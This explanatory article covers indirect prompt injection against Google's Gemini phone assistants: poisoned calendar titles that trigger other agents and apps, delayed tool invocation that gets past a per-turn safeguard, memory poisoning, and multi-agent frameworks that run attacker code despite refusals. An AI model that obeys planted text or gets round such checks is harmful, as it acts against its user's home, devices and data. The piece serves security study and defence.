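# Automatic agent invocation and automatic app invocation: how prompt injection spreads through phone-based AI assistants

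## What are automatic agent invocation and automatic app invocation?

Automatic agent invocation and automatic app invocation are attacks on phone-based AI assistants. In both, an attacker plants text in something the assistant will read for its user, such as a calendar entry or an email. The text causes another component of the assistant, or another app on the phone, to act without the user's consent. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) named both attacks and tested them on Google's Gemini-based assistants.

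One of their demonstrations took place in an apartment in Tel Aviv. A stranger sends the user an invitation to a meeting, and the title of the invitation contains instructions for the assistant. The invitation lands in the user's calendar. Later the user asks the assistant what the week holds, and the assistant reads out the events, the stranger's among them. Nothing else happens yet. Then the user makes a short, polite reply of the kind that usually ends such an exchange, and the windows open. (What moved, according to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), were internet-connected shutters over the four windows of the living room and kitchen.)

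The user had asked for a list of appointments, and a calendar has no control over shutters. The way the assistant divides its work helps explain how text in the calendar could move them.

### The parts of the assistant

An assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer a phone's user and act for them through agents and apps. In the Gemini assistants, a central language model called the orchestrator talks with the user, plans the task and calls the agents. An agent is a component with its own tools that serves one domain, such as the calendar or the smart home. A tool performs a single operation, such as finding a free hour, sending an invitation or deleting an event. If the user wants a meeting with a colleague, the orchestrator breaks the request into steps and the calendar agent uses its tools to carry them out.

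At the time of the study, Gemini had agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home, and others that drew on YouTube, Google Maps and Google Hotels. The Utilities agent, on Android, opens apps and links and operates phone functions. The selection varied by device, and Nassi and colleagues note that the Android version might have more tools than the iPhone and web versions. Gemini could operate lights, climate control and window coverings, but Google withheld some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras, according to a Google list that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his website.

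The model's context is all the text it has when it decides what to do next, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the agents have retrieved. An outsider can add text to the context through what the agents retrieve. When the user asks about the week's events, for example, the titles of those events enter the context, and strangers may have written some of those titles.

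A person can see that a strange order in a calendar entry is part of the entry, but a language model does not reliably make that distinction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the user's input apart, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, whoever wrote the earlier ones. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside material as data, but the underlying technology still does not separate the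 two. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when the attacker was usually the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone else plants instructions in material that the assistant reads for its user, making the user the victim. They found, for example, that instructions on a web page could take effect in Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when a user had the page open beside it, even if the user couldn't see the text. They compared processing such text to running arbitrary code, and warned that it could control whether and how a model calls other software. Assistants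 had little other software to call in 2023, but by 2025 they could use it to control calendars, boilers and video calls.

### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort the attacks on Gemini into five threat classes. The first is short-term context poisoning, in which injected text enters the context of a single session and influences what the assistant does until the session ends. The other four classes build on this one. By itself, it changes only what the assistant tells the user. In one demonstration, the assistant answered a question about the calendar with a stream of abuse, and in another it recommended that the user put money into a crowdfunding project.

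Long-term memory poisoning makes a prompt injection persist. Gemini stores facts about the user under "Saved Info" and draws on them in later conversations, so an instruction saved there can influence sessions in which the assistant doesn't read the attacker's original text again. For this class of attack, the paper relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

The remaining classes all involve an action and differ in which agent or app carries it out. In tool misuse, the agent that read the injected text uses its own tools against the user. In the paper's example, the injected text is in the title of a calendar event. When the user asks for the week's appointments, the calendar agent fetches them, and the injected text causes that same agent to delete one.

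In automatic agent invocation, one agent reads the attacker's text and a different agent acts on it, as with the shutters. The calendar agent read the title, but the tool that moves the shutters belongs to the Google Home agent. In automatic app invocation, the action takes place outside the assistant, in another app on the phone. In the paper's example, the calendar agent reads a title, and after the user's next reply Zoom opens, joins a meeting that the attacker has set up and streams the user's video to it.

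| Threat class | Example | Agent that read the text | Agent that acted | App that opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An event disappears from the calendar | Calendar | Calendar | None |
| Automatic agent invocation | The shutters open | Calendar | Google Home | None |
| Automatic app invocation | The user's video goes to a stranger | Calendar | Utilities | Zoom |

The paper does not separate these categories perfectly. Nassi and colleagues describe automatic agent invocation as a form of tool misuse, and their summary of attack paths even lists the deleted event as an invocation of the calendar agent. The definition in their text is more useful, and under it an attack is agent invocation if one agent read the text and a different agent acted.

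The Zoom row of the table has an entry under both "agent that acted" and "app that opened". The planted title could not open Zoom directly. It led the orchestrator to call the Utilities agent, which opened the app. The paper's app attacks follow this same path, though several open a web browser instead of Zoom. App invocation, as demonstrated in the paper, is therefore agent invocation that also crosses the boundary between the assistant and the rest of the phone.

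A defence that reliably kept one agent's text from setting off another agent would therefore have stopped the app attacks as well, but guarding only the opening of apps would not have stopped the attack on the shutters. App attacks also have a narrower range of targets, because the extra step from Utilities to another app relies on permissions that the operating system grants. The authors report that this step works only on Android, through the Gemini app or Google Assistant.

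Both attacks involve a hand-off, in which the assistant passes control to another agent or app. Google had tried to restrict hand-offs between agents. In the design Nassi and colleagues describe, only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's context is private. But an agent's output goes back to the orchestrator, and the attacks depend on this.

### Why the hand-offs are escalation

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them a calendar invitation, which should do no more than add an event to their calendar. Tool misuse also lets the sender delete other events, but the damage stays within the calendar. Agent invocation gives the sender some control over the person's home. App invocation gives the sender the use of a camera or a browser, along with permissions that the user gave to those apps and that none of Gemini's own agents had. Nassi and colleagues call this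 an escalation of privileges, meaning that the attacker gains powers that the agent that read the invitation did not have.

One can object that this isn't privilege escalation, because the assistant has the same permissions after the attack as before. The user had already connected it to both the calendar and the home. In ordinary computer security, escalation means something like an intruder turning a guest account into an administrator's, but here the intruder has no account.

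The objection is right about the assistant, but it leaves out how much the attacker's position has changed. Security engineers call a component a "confused deputy" when it has many privileges and makes a request on behalf of someone with few. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no known fix removes the confusion. He advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. On that assumption, each agent that Google adds behind the same orchestrator increases what an attacker might do with a poisoned calendar entry, even if the calendar agent itself doesn't change.

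The terminology has since changed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Nassi co-wrote, reserves "privilege escalation" for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do things that its training or developer's instructions tell it to refuse. It classifies the two hand-offs as "lateral movement", the usual term for an intruder's spread from one system to the next. It calls the hand-off "cross-agent movement" when one agent compromises the orchestrator's context and so causes another agent to run, and "cross-application movement" when the attack uses the assistant's operating-system permissions to start other apps.

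There is a good reason to keep jailbreaking and hand-offs apart. Brodt and colleagues observe that an injection may need no jailbreak at all if it asks only for things the model would do under normal conditions. Opening the shutters is a service that the assistant exists to provide. A model with perfect manners, trained to refuse every harmful request, could still open them for a stranger, because the request looks harmless and the fault lies in who made it. (The same authors are not strict about their categories. In their own table of incidents they enter the delayed timing of the Gemini attacks under privilege escalation, and they describe the scheme as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy.)

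These attacks spread within one device, unlike Morris II, an experimental worm from 2024 that copied itself from one user's email assistant to another's.

### The study behind the terms

Nassi and colleagues tested three Gemini assistants: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The injected text could arrive in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the title of a shared document. Nassi, Cohen and Yair write on the paper's website that the mobile tests covered both the Android and iPhone versions.

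The paper presents fourteen attack scenarios: six of app invocation, three of agent invocation, three of short-term context poisoning, and one each of long-term memory poisoning and tool misuse. The authors say they demonstrated all fourteen, but the paper describes actual runs of only eleven. They infer the phishing scenario from the crowdfunding link, since an attacker could as easily supply a link to a fake login page. They infer the worm scenario from a demonstration that sent the subject line of a user's email to an outside server. The disinformation scenario rests on Rehberger's earlier work.

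The researchers ran the experiments in a controlled setting and only on their own accounts. Their evidence is a set of video recordings, which show that the attacks were possible on Google's live products in early 2025. The evidence does not include a success rate over repeated trials, so we can't tell from it how often an attempt would have worked.

The researchers assume the attacker is an ordinary person who knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation, an email or a file. The attacker has no access to the AI model's inner workings and needs no special hardware or training in machine learning. Cohen told WIRED that the planted instructions were in plain English. In the researchers' scenarios, the attacker could be a burglar, a jealous spouse, a boss who wants to know where an employee is, or an obsessive fan.

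The attack works only if the assistant reads the planted text, so the victim has to ask about meetings, emails or files. Security researchers call an attack "one-click" if the victim must do something and "zero-click" if not. The paper calls this attack "half-click" because the victim must act, but many people check their calendar several times a day anyway.

A more serious doubt is whether the calendar attacks work under Google Calendar's default setting. Users can choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default. The researchers answered that they had also carried out some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles, which the calendar setting doesn't affect. In the paper they also argue that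 most people probably never change the default. That supports their case only if the default lets strangers' invitations appear automatically, and if Wen is right it counts against them. They reply more convincingly that several of the attackers they worry about, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, are already known senders.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video, and described a high-priority effort to fix the problems. Wen said that no malicious hackers had exploited them. The researchers presented their work publicly in August 2025 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. SafeBreach (2026), the security firm where Yair worked at the time of the study,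 later reported new injections that got past the 2025 fixes, and Google updated its filters again.

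## How can text read by one agent set another to work?

The attack on the shutters takes two turns of conversation, and the attacker takes part in neither. The attacker only supplies a line of text, which is already in the calendar when the conversation begins.

### From the calendar to the shutters

For each step in the sequence that Nassi and colleagues describe, the table lists who wrote the text the assistant is working from and whose authority allows the step to go ahead.

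| Step | Who supplied the text | Whose authority the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the week's meetings | The user | The user's |
| The orchestrator calls the calendar agent | The orchestrator, working from the user's question | The user's permission to read the calendar |
| The calendar agent returns the event titles | Everyone who created an event, the attacker included | The same permission |
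| The titles enter the orchestrator's context | The same people | None, since nothing acts yet |
| The user makes a polite reply | The user | None, since the reply asks for nothing |
| The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which moves the shutters | The orchestrator, working from the attacker's title | The user's permission to control the home |

The attacker's own authority never appears in the right-hand column. The shutters moved on the user's authority, and that authority was genuine.

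Each component seems to have worked as designed. The calendar agent returned the events the user had asked for, including the stranger's. The orchestrator chose the next step based on the text in its context, as it was built to do. The Google Home agent then received a valid call from the orchestrator, the only component allowed to call it.

The calendar lists an organiser for each invitation, but when the titles enter the context, they become tokens like any others, without that attribution. The orchestrator can then act on a stranger's request as if the user had made it.

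Nassi and colleagues write that the injection "occurred" when the user replied. It makes more sense to place it one turn earlier, when the title entered the context, because a polite reply would have triggered nothing if the planted text had not already been there.

### Why the guardrails were not enough

Nassi and colleagues report two Google guardrails meant to stop one agent from setting off another: only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's context is private.

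The attack obeys both rules. The calendar agent only returns a title to the orchestrator, which then calls the Google Home agent, as the first rule requires. That rule doesn't restrict whose text can lead the orchestrator to make a call.

The privacy rule fails for a similar reason. It keeps the calendar agent's working material from the other agents, but the agent can still include the planted text in its output to the orchestrator, which passes it to the Google Home agent as an ordinary command. The rule may also make the attack harder for the Google Home agent to notice, because that agent can't check the calendar agent's context to see where the command came from.

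Google could not close this route by withholding the calendar agent's output, because the agent is useful only if its output reaches the orchestrator. For some requests the agent could return less. For instance, a user looking for a free hour needs only the times of events. But a user who asks about Tuesday's meeting wants to know what it is called, and any request that depends on what other people have written will bring their words into the context.

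### Delayed invocation

The shutters move only after the user replies because the delay gets round a further restriction, separate from the two guardrails, that applied only within a single turn of the conversation. Without that restriction, the orchestrator could presumably act on a planted title at once.

Johann Rehberger found this restriction in November 2023 while testing Google Bard, as Gemini was then called, and described it in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Planted instructions could make Gemini use several of its tools, then called extensions, in a single turn, including those for flights and hotels. They could not make it use the Workspace extension, which gave access to the user's email and documents. Rehberger inferred, only from which extensions ran and which did not, that once untrusted material had entered the context, Gemini would not call its more sensitive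 tools in the same turn.

Rehberger then wrote an email containing an instruction for Gemini to follow on the next turn, and asked Gemini to summarise the email, which it did. When he made his next request, Gemini called the Workspace extension, found a document about cats in his Google Drive and copied its text into the chat. The restriction had applied only to the turn in which Gemini read the email.

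In delayed invocation, the assistant reads the planted text in one turn and makes the call in a later one, where the call looks like the user's own. No agent has just fetched anything from outside, so a check confined to the later turn finds a user message followed by a tool call, which is what normal use looks like. The planted text is still in the context because the assistant keeps earlier turns to answer follow-up questions.

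An injected instruction can also reach a later turn through the assistant's own answer. Rehberger gives an example in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, his account of the memory attack that Nassi and colleagues rely on. A document led Gemini to include in its summary an instruction that depended on the user's next reply. When Rehberger replied, Gemini saved false facts about him, including his age, to its long-term memory. He compares the attack to phishing because the attacker has to get the user to continue the conversation, though he says this is probably not difficult.

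Rehberger's first demonstration did little harm. It brought a private document into a chat that only the document's owner could see, and Google had already closed the route he knew of for sending that text to anyone else. He warned in the same post that the impact would be high if Google added extensions that could write or post things. Google rated the later memory attack as low in both likelihood and impact. In February 2025, Nassi and colleagues reported that the same underlying technique could operate a boiler. Google had known of the technique for about fifteen months by then.

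Google later blocked the plain form of delayed invocation, so the newer injections described in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) used a variant. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had blocked the variant too.

### Windows, boiler and lights

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated automatic agent invocation on household equipment in three demonstrations, all through Gemini's mobile application. Each demonstration began with the title of a calendar invitation and required the user to ask the same question and give the same polite reply. Gemini then opened the windows in one demonstration, turned on the boiler in another and switched the lights in the third.

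The paper describes Gemini turning the lights on, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair write on the paper's website that it turned the light off, and WIRED also describes lights going out. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, since a tool that can switch a light on can usually switch it off. The appendix should give the invitation title for the lights but repeats the one for the windows, probably because of a copying error. The case for the lights therefore depends on the video more than the other two cases do.

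In the abstract of their talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, Nassi and colleagues called the movement between Gemini's agents "inter-agent lateral movement". They listed control of the boiler, lights and window as examples of an attack spreading from Gemini to other applications on the phone. The paper's classification is easier to defend, because the tool that operated the equipment belonged to one of Gemini's own agents.

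Like the rest of the study's evidence, these recordings come without success rates. They also don't show which defences the attack overcame. Google has described several other defences for Gemini, including requests for user confirmation and classifiers that look for injected instructions, but Nassi and colleagues say only that these "were ineffective or weren't deployed" at the time. The recordings are stronger evidence if the attack beat a working classifier than if none was deployed.

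The videos show that a calendar entry could trigger equipment in someone's home and that the guardrails did not reliably prevent this. One successful run is enough to support a claim about the design.

### How well does the "confused deputy" fit?

Rehberger, like David C, calls the problem a "confused deputy". The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) recounts it in *The Confused Deputy* as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

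Tymshare's customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

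The customer had no right to access the billing file. The compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf, which makes it a deputy. It was confused because its authority came from both the customer who ran it and the permission Tymshare had given it, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

Much of this carries over to Gemini. Someone who lacks permission to do something gets it done through a program that has permission, and the check passes because it looks only at the program. Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Likewise, reading out a stranger's event title became far more dangerous once the same assistant could operate a boiler.

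But the compiler and the assistant fail at different points. The customer entered a file name in a field meant for one, and the compiler correctly treated it as a name but applied the wrong party's authority. Gemini fails earlier, when it treats part of an event title as a request. The attacker's position also differs, because Hardy's customer gave the compiler its orders directly, whereas the sender of the invitation relies on the victim to use the assistant.

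This difference affects the remedy. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", in Hardy's phrase, and state whose authority it was using. An attempt to write debugging output to the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. An orchestrator could make a similar statement before each call, but the statement could not be trusted, because a language model cannot reliably tell which text led to its decision.

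Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A program can act only on things for which it holds a token. The customer would have had no token for the billing file, and so could not have passed one to the compiler. Capabilities would help protect an assistant if its orchestrator held only the calendar token while answering a question about the calendar. But if the orchestrator already held the token for the shutters, planted text could lead it to use that token as easily as any other permission.

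There is also some disagreement about which component is the deputy. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) applies the term to the agents that read the attacker's material, because they pass on the attacker's request as their own trustworthy output. That describes the calendar agent's role well, but it stretches Hardy's term, because the calendar agent has no authority over the shutters to misuse. In Hardy's sense, the deputy is the orchestrator, which can call the Google Home agent.

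A more abstract version of the idea avoids some of these difficulties. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They relate their definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted results. The calendar attack violates that requirement because an untrusted title determined what happened to the shutters. This description of the problem applies whether the program mistook a name, a permission or a request.

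### Agents outside the phone

Google's assistant is a multi-agent system, in which several agents built on language models divide a task among themselves. Programmers also build such systems from open-source frameworks, and these are easier to study because researchers can run the same attack hundreds of times and count the results. Triedman and colleagues did this with the frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT.

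They separate what an agent reports into data and metadata. Data is the content the user wanted, such as the text of a web page. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as a progress report or an error message, and the system uses it to decide what to do next. For example, if an agent reports that it could not open a file, a good orchestrator will try something else. The attack exploits this adaptability. The user asks the system to look at a file or web page where the attacker has put a false error report and some program code. The agent that reads it passes on the error as if it were real, and the system has another agent run the code in response. In most of the tests, that code would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

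The researchers also define the attack formally, treating the system as a set of agents, A, with a set of connections between them, C. They record each run as an action trace, an ordered list of what the agents did. An attack is an input document after which the rest of the trace consists of actions the attacker specified. The calendar attack nearly fits this definition, but its trace has to span two turns of conversation. After reading the planted title, the assistant first gives the user a normal answer, so the attacker's actions start later than the definition suggests.

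For the main experiment, in which a web page led the system to download and run the code, Triedman and colleagues used five orchestrators (ways of organising the agents) and up to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). They varied the wording of the user's request and the form of the false error, and ran each variant ten times, for a total of sixty runs per pairing of model and orchestrator. To count successes safely, they changed the agent that executes code so that it left a mark in a file instead of running the attacker's program.

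Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of runs, depending on the orchestrator. These averages should be read with some caution because, for four of the five orchestrators, they are lower than the simple mean of the paper's figures for each model. The simple means range from about 49 to 77 percent. Individual results vary far more, from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100 percent for GPT-4o mini in one AutoGen arrangement.

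The agents in that arrangement took turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing the next one, and the attack still worked. Controlling the order of calls, as Google does with its rule that only the orchestrator may call an agent, therefore gives little protection if the attacker's text reaches an agent that can do harm. Google's design was stricter in that Gemini's agents worked in private contexts, whereas in all the arrangements that Triedman and colleagues describe, each agent could see part of what the others had done.

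Refusals by individual models didn't protect the systems either. When the user directly asked GPT-4o to run the harmful code, it refused in 72 percent of cases and never complied. In the web attack, systems built on the same model ran the attacker's code in 58 to 90 percent of trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program itself, with a note advising against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

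Longer attacks worked less well. In Crew AI, the researchers also tried to make the system gather a user's personal details, download a program and use it to send the details away. This attack succeeded in 3 to 27 percent of runs when delivered through a web page, compared with 17 to 62 percent for the attack that opened remote control. They think the number of steps is the likely reason. They also suggest that more capable orchestrators carry out long attacks more reliably, and the attack did succeed more often with GPT-4o in that role than with GPT-4o mini. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not support the idea that a more capable orchestrator is safer.

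Triedman and colleagues present their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection. They tried three injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in at most 1 percent of runs. This result shows that the form of the planted text matters a great deal, but not that the two attacks differ in kind, since in both an attacker puts instructions into material that the system reads for its user. The calendar attack is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and it also passed control from one agent to another.

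They also discuss work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which planted text copies itself from agent to agent. Lee and Tiwari report that such text led multi-agent systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80 percent of the time. In the attack on the shutters, the text doesn't need to copy itself because it only has to pass through the orchestrator once.

These figures do not provide a success rate for Google's Gemini assistant, which would have to come from repeated trials on that assistant. Triedman and colleagues did test Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Nassi and colleagues name as a possible orchestrator in Google's assistants. But the results depended heavily on the software around the model. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attacker's code ran in 88 percent of the web trials under one AutoGen orchestrator and in 14 percent under MetaGPT. The frameworks also needed no second message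 from the user, and Triedman and colleagues did not attack any live service.

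## How can an assistant open or operate other apps?

The attack on the shutters stayed inside Gemini. To order a taxi or join a video call, an assistant has to use another app, and Android isolates apps from one another.

### The boundary between apps

Android gives every app its own user ID, much as an office computer gives every employee an account. The core of the operating system then stops apps from reading each other's private files and memory, a separation called the app sandbox. An app has to send any request to another app through Android, which can check where the request came from before delivering it.

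Apps also need permissions, which come in several levels listed in Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*. Android grants "normal" permissions, such as internet access, automatically when the user installs an app. Since Android 6.0, according to the Android Open Source Project, an app must ask the user for "dangerous" permissions, such as camera access, while it is running. Some permissions go only to privileged apps, which the manufacturer builds into the phone's system software. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*, the phone won't start unless the manufacturer explicitly grants or denies each of these permissions.

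A permission applies only to the app that receives it. If a user lets a video-call app use the camera, the assistant doesn't also get camera access. But an assistant that can make the video-call app start a call doesn't need its own camera permission.

An assistant can get another app to do something by opening a link, calling a function the app offers, or operating the app's screen.

### Opening a link

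When an assistant opens a link, it gives Android an address, which Android passes to an app registered to handle it. For an ordinary web address, Android can check with the website that the app belongs to that website. If it does, the address is an "app link" and opens in the app. Most other web addresses open in the browser. Apps can also register addresses with their own prefix, without confirmation from any website. If several installed apps register the same prefix, Android asks the user to choose.

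Any app on the screen can use this route without a special permission. The receiving app gets the whole address, including details such as a meeting number. Android may also identify the app that sent the link, but developers can't rely on this because the sender can falsify it.

The user sees the other app open, but Android normally doesn't ask for approval first. Any such request has to come from the assistant before it opens the link or from the receiving app afterwards. For example, a video-call app's developer might choose to show a preview before the app turns on the camera.

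What a link can do also depends on the app that receives it. An app's developer decides which addresses the app accepts and what it does with them, whereas a browser will try to load almost any web address. Gemini's Utilities agent opens apps and links this way, and the 2025 attacks on the browser and Zoom used that agent.

### Calling a function through AppFunctions

With AppFunctions, an app's developer lets assistants call particular operations in the app. A notes app might offer functions for creating, editing and listing notes. Google's Android Developers page *Overview of AppFunctions* describes the process. The developer marks the functions in the app's code, and Google's software library generates a file that lists them, which Android indexes. When the user makes a request, the assistant searches the index, selects a function, fills in the required details, such as a new note's title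 and text, and has Android run it.

The app doesn't have to appear on the screen. Android can wake it to run the function, and the result goes back to the assistant. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives an example from Samsung's Galaxy S26. When the user asks for pictures of a cat, Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app, and the photos appear inside Gemini.

#### Who may call a function

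A caller needs a permission named EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Google has changed the rules for holding it several times, and some early descriptions no longer apply.

*Add AppFunctions related permissions*, Fahrezi's note on a change to Android's source code, describes two permissions in the first version. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS was for preinstalled apps that served as the phone's assistant. The other, more trusted permission was for certain system apps, and other apps could not opt out of calls from apps that held it. The news site Android Authority described this version before Android 16 came out. Adesina then opened EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to any privileged system app, whether or not it was the assistant, in *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*.

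*Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, a later change by MingWei, left two definitions of the permission in the source code, and a setting determines which one each build of Android uses. One definition allows only privileged system apps to hold the permission. The other makes it a normal permission that any app can get at installation, but the app must also be on the device's list of allowed callers, and the user can approve or block its access. Under either definition, a downloaded app can't call other apps' functions just by requesting the permission.

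Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* still describes callers as trusted apps with system privileges and calls them "agents". For Gemini, "agent" here means the whole assistant, not a single component such as the calendar agent. A second permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_SYSTEM, also lets its holder call functions, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*.

#### Whether an app can refuse a caller

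According to Adesina's version of the source code, apps could still refuse callers that held EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Google's current documentation describes no way for an app to refuse one caller while accepting another. In Android 16, a function could receive the name and signing certificate of the app that called it, although Google strongly advised developers not to treat callers differently. According to Android Developers, from Android 17 the name is always blank and the certificate always unknown. An app can still switch a function off or offer it only while a certain screen is open, but either restriction affects every caller.

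An update to Android 17, which Google numbers 37.2, adds settings screens where users can control which assistants may use which apps, according to Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager*. For instance, a user could let an assistant use a notes app but not a messaging app. Google's list of the changes, Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), dates from late August.

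However, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default unless an app's developer has declared that the app supports this kind of user control. The user has to go into the settings to restrict that access. Google plans to ignore the declaration in a future release, which presumably means that all apps will then come under user control.

Where consent is necessary, the assistant can ask for it when it opens a session, a period of activity for which it names the apps to use. According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession*, one consent can cover repeated use of the same app during a session. Sessions close automatically after a maximum time, which Google doesn't specify there.

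Google is also adding ways to see what assistants do. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reports a new settings page for agents that can access information or take actions in other apps, though the page was still empty on the reporter's phone. According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution*, an assistant's call can also carry a label for the privacy settings with the reason for the call, such as a direct request from the user.

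Few apps could use the whole system with Gemini by mid-2026. In February, McCullough wrote that Gemini could already automate tasks in calendar, notes and to-do apps on phones from several manufacturers. For other developers, the connection to Gemini was still in private preview in May. Android Developers named the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk as one participant. Its functions could send messages and start voice calls, so a prompt injection that reached them could do more than one that reached a shopping list.

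### Screen automation

Many apps offer no functions for an assistant to call, but screen automation lets it use some of them anyway. Gemini reads what the app displays, then taps, scrolls and types. The app's developer doesn't have to write any code for this.

To open or operate other apps, an assistant needs a different permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Android Authority reports that only apps signed with a certificate on a list in the operating system can hold it. The assistant must then ask the user for approval, either for one session or for all future ones. Android can also restrict which other apps the assistant opens or operates during the session. The e Foundation's published source code for its variant of Android includes error messages for a locked phone and for a user who refuses, so an assistant apparently can't begin a session in either case.

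Gemini carries out the task in a virtual phone that runs in the background, and continues even if the user closes the chat. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user can watch the task live, stop it or take over. In the settings, the user can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow".

Google says Gemini may also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts. During the task, it may hand control back to the user to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a purchase. Before messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to ask" for confirmation, and then carries out the step itself. Google words these descriptions cautiously and lists making a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes Gemini might make.

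On this help page and in McCullough's announcement, Google doesn't mention any signal that tells the receiving app an assistant is using it. The assistant's taps may look much like a person's to the app. When an app offers functions, its developer has at least chosen what an assistant can call, but screen automation may operate apps whose developers made no such choice.

Gemini can reach some services through a direct connection, without needing the phone's app or the screen. Google calls these services Connected Apps. If one of them can do the task, Gemini uses it instead of screen automation.

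### Gemini Intelligence in late 2026

In May 2026, Google announced Gemini Intelligence, a suite of features for high-end Android phones that includes its newer automation. Phones need a flagship processor and at least 12 gigabytes of memory, among other requirements, according to 9to5Google. The site reported in August that task automation supported more than 40 apps.

The suite was at first available only in the United States and South Korea, on the Pixel 11 series, Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and Samsung's latest folding phones, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini Intelligence anche su Pixel 10 e motorola signature 27*. On 10 November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that it was expanding to devices including the Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27. The cheaper Pixel 10a did not get it. Multi-step automation is now also available in India, Japan and the United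 Kingdom, but not on the Pixel 10 in South Korea, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*.

Screen automation predates that expansion. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* reports that American Pixel 10 owners had it in March for a handful of apps such as Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks. By November, Gemini could also order groceries and make restaurant reservations. Another feature, Proactive Gemini Actions, can pick out groceries mentioned in the user's conversations and add them to a shopping list in Google Keep, Google's notes app.

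In May, Google said that Gemini Intelligence would start a task only when the user told it to and would need the user to confirm any purchase, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*.

#### The Pixel 10 test

*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), an Android Authority article, describes ordinary use of the feature. Singh couldn't find the setting that Google's help pages describe, so he turned the feature on by asking Gemini to do something in a supported app. A pop-up then asked whether Gemini could proceed, and he had to approve each app separately.

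He first asked Gemini to find Uber options for a ride to the airport and check whether prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the app much as he would have, then reported the price of each type of vehicle and confirmed that the prices didn't include a surge. He also asked for a few groceries and a repeat of an old coffee order through the Indian delivery apps Blinkit and Zomato. Those requests took some back-and-forth, but he was satisfied with the results.

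A small window showed Gemini at work, and Singh could stop it or take over. Gemini stopped at the checkout page and asked him to review the order and make the payment himself.

Singh's account agrees with Google's about payment, but before that step Gemini had read his options and past purchases to compare fares or repeat an order, and had filled a basket without asking him about each tap. Singh watched mainly because the experience was new, and he points out that the feature is meant to free people to do something else.

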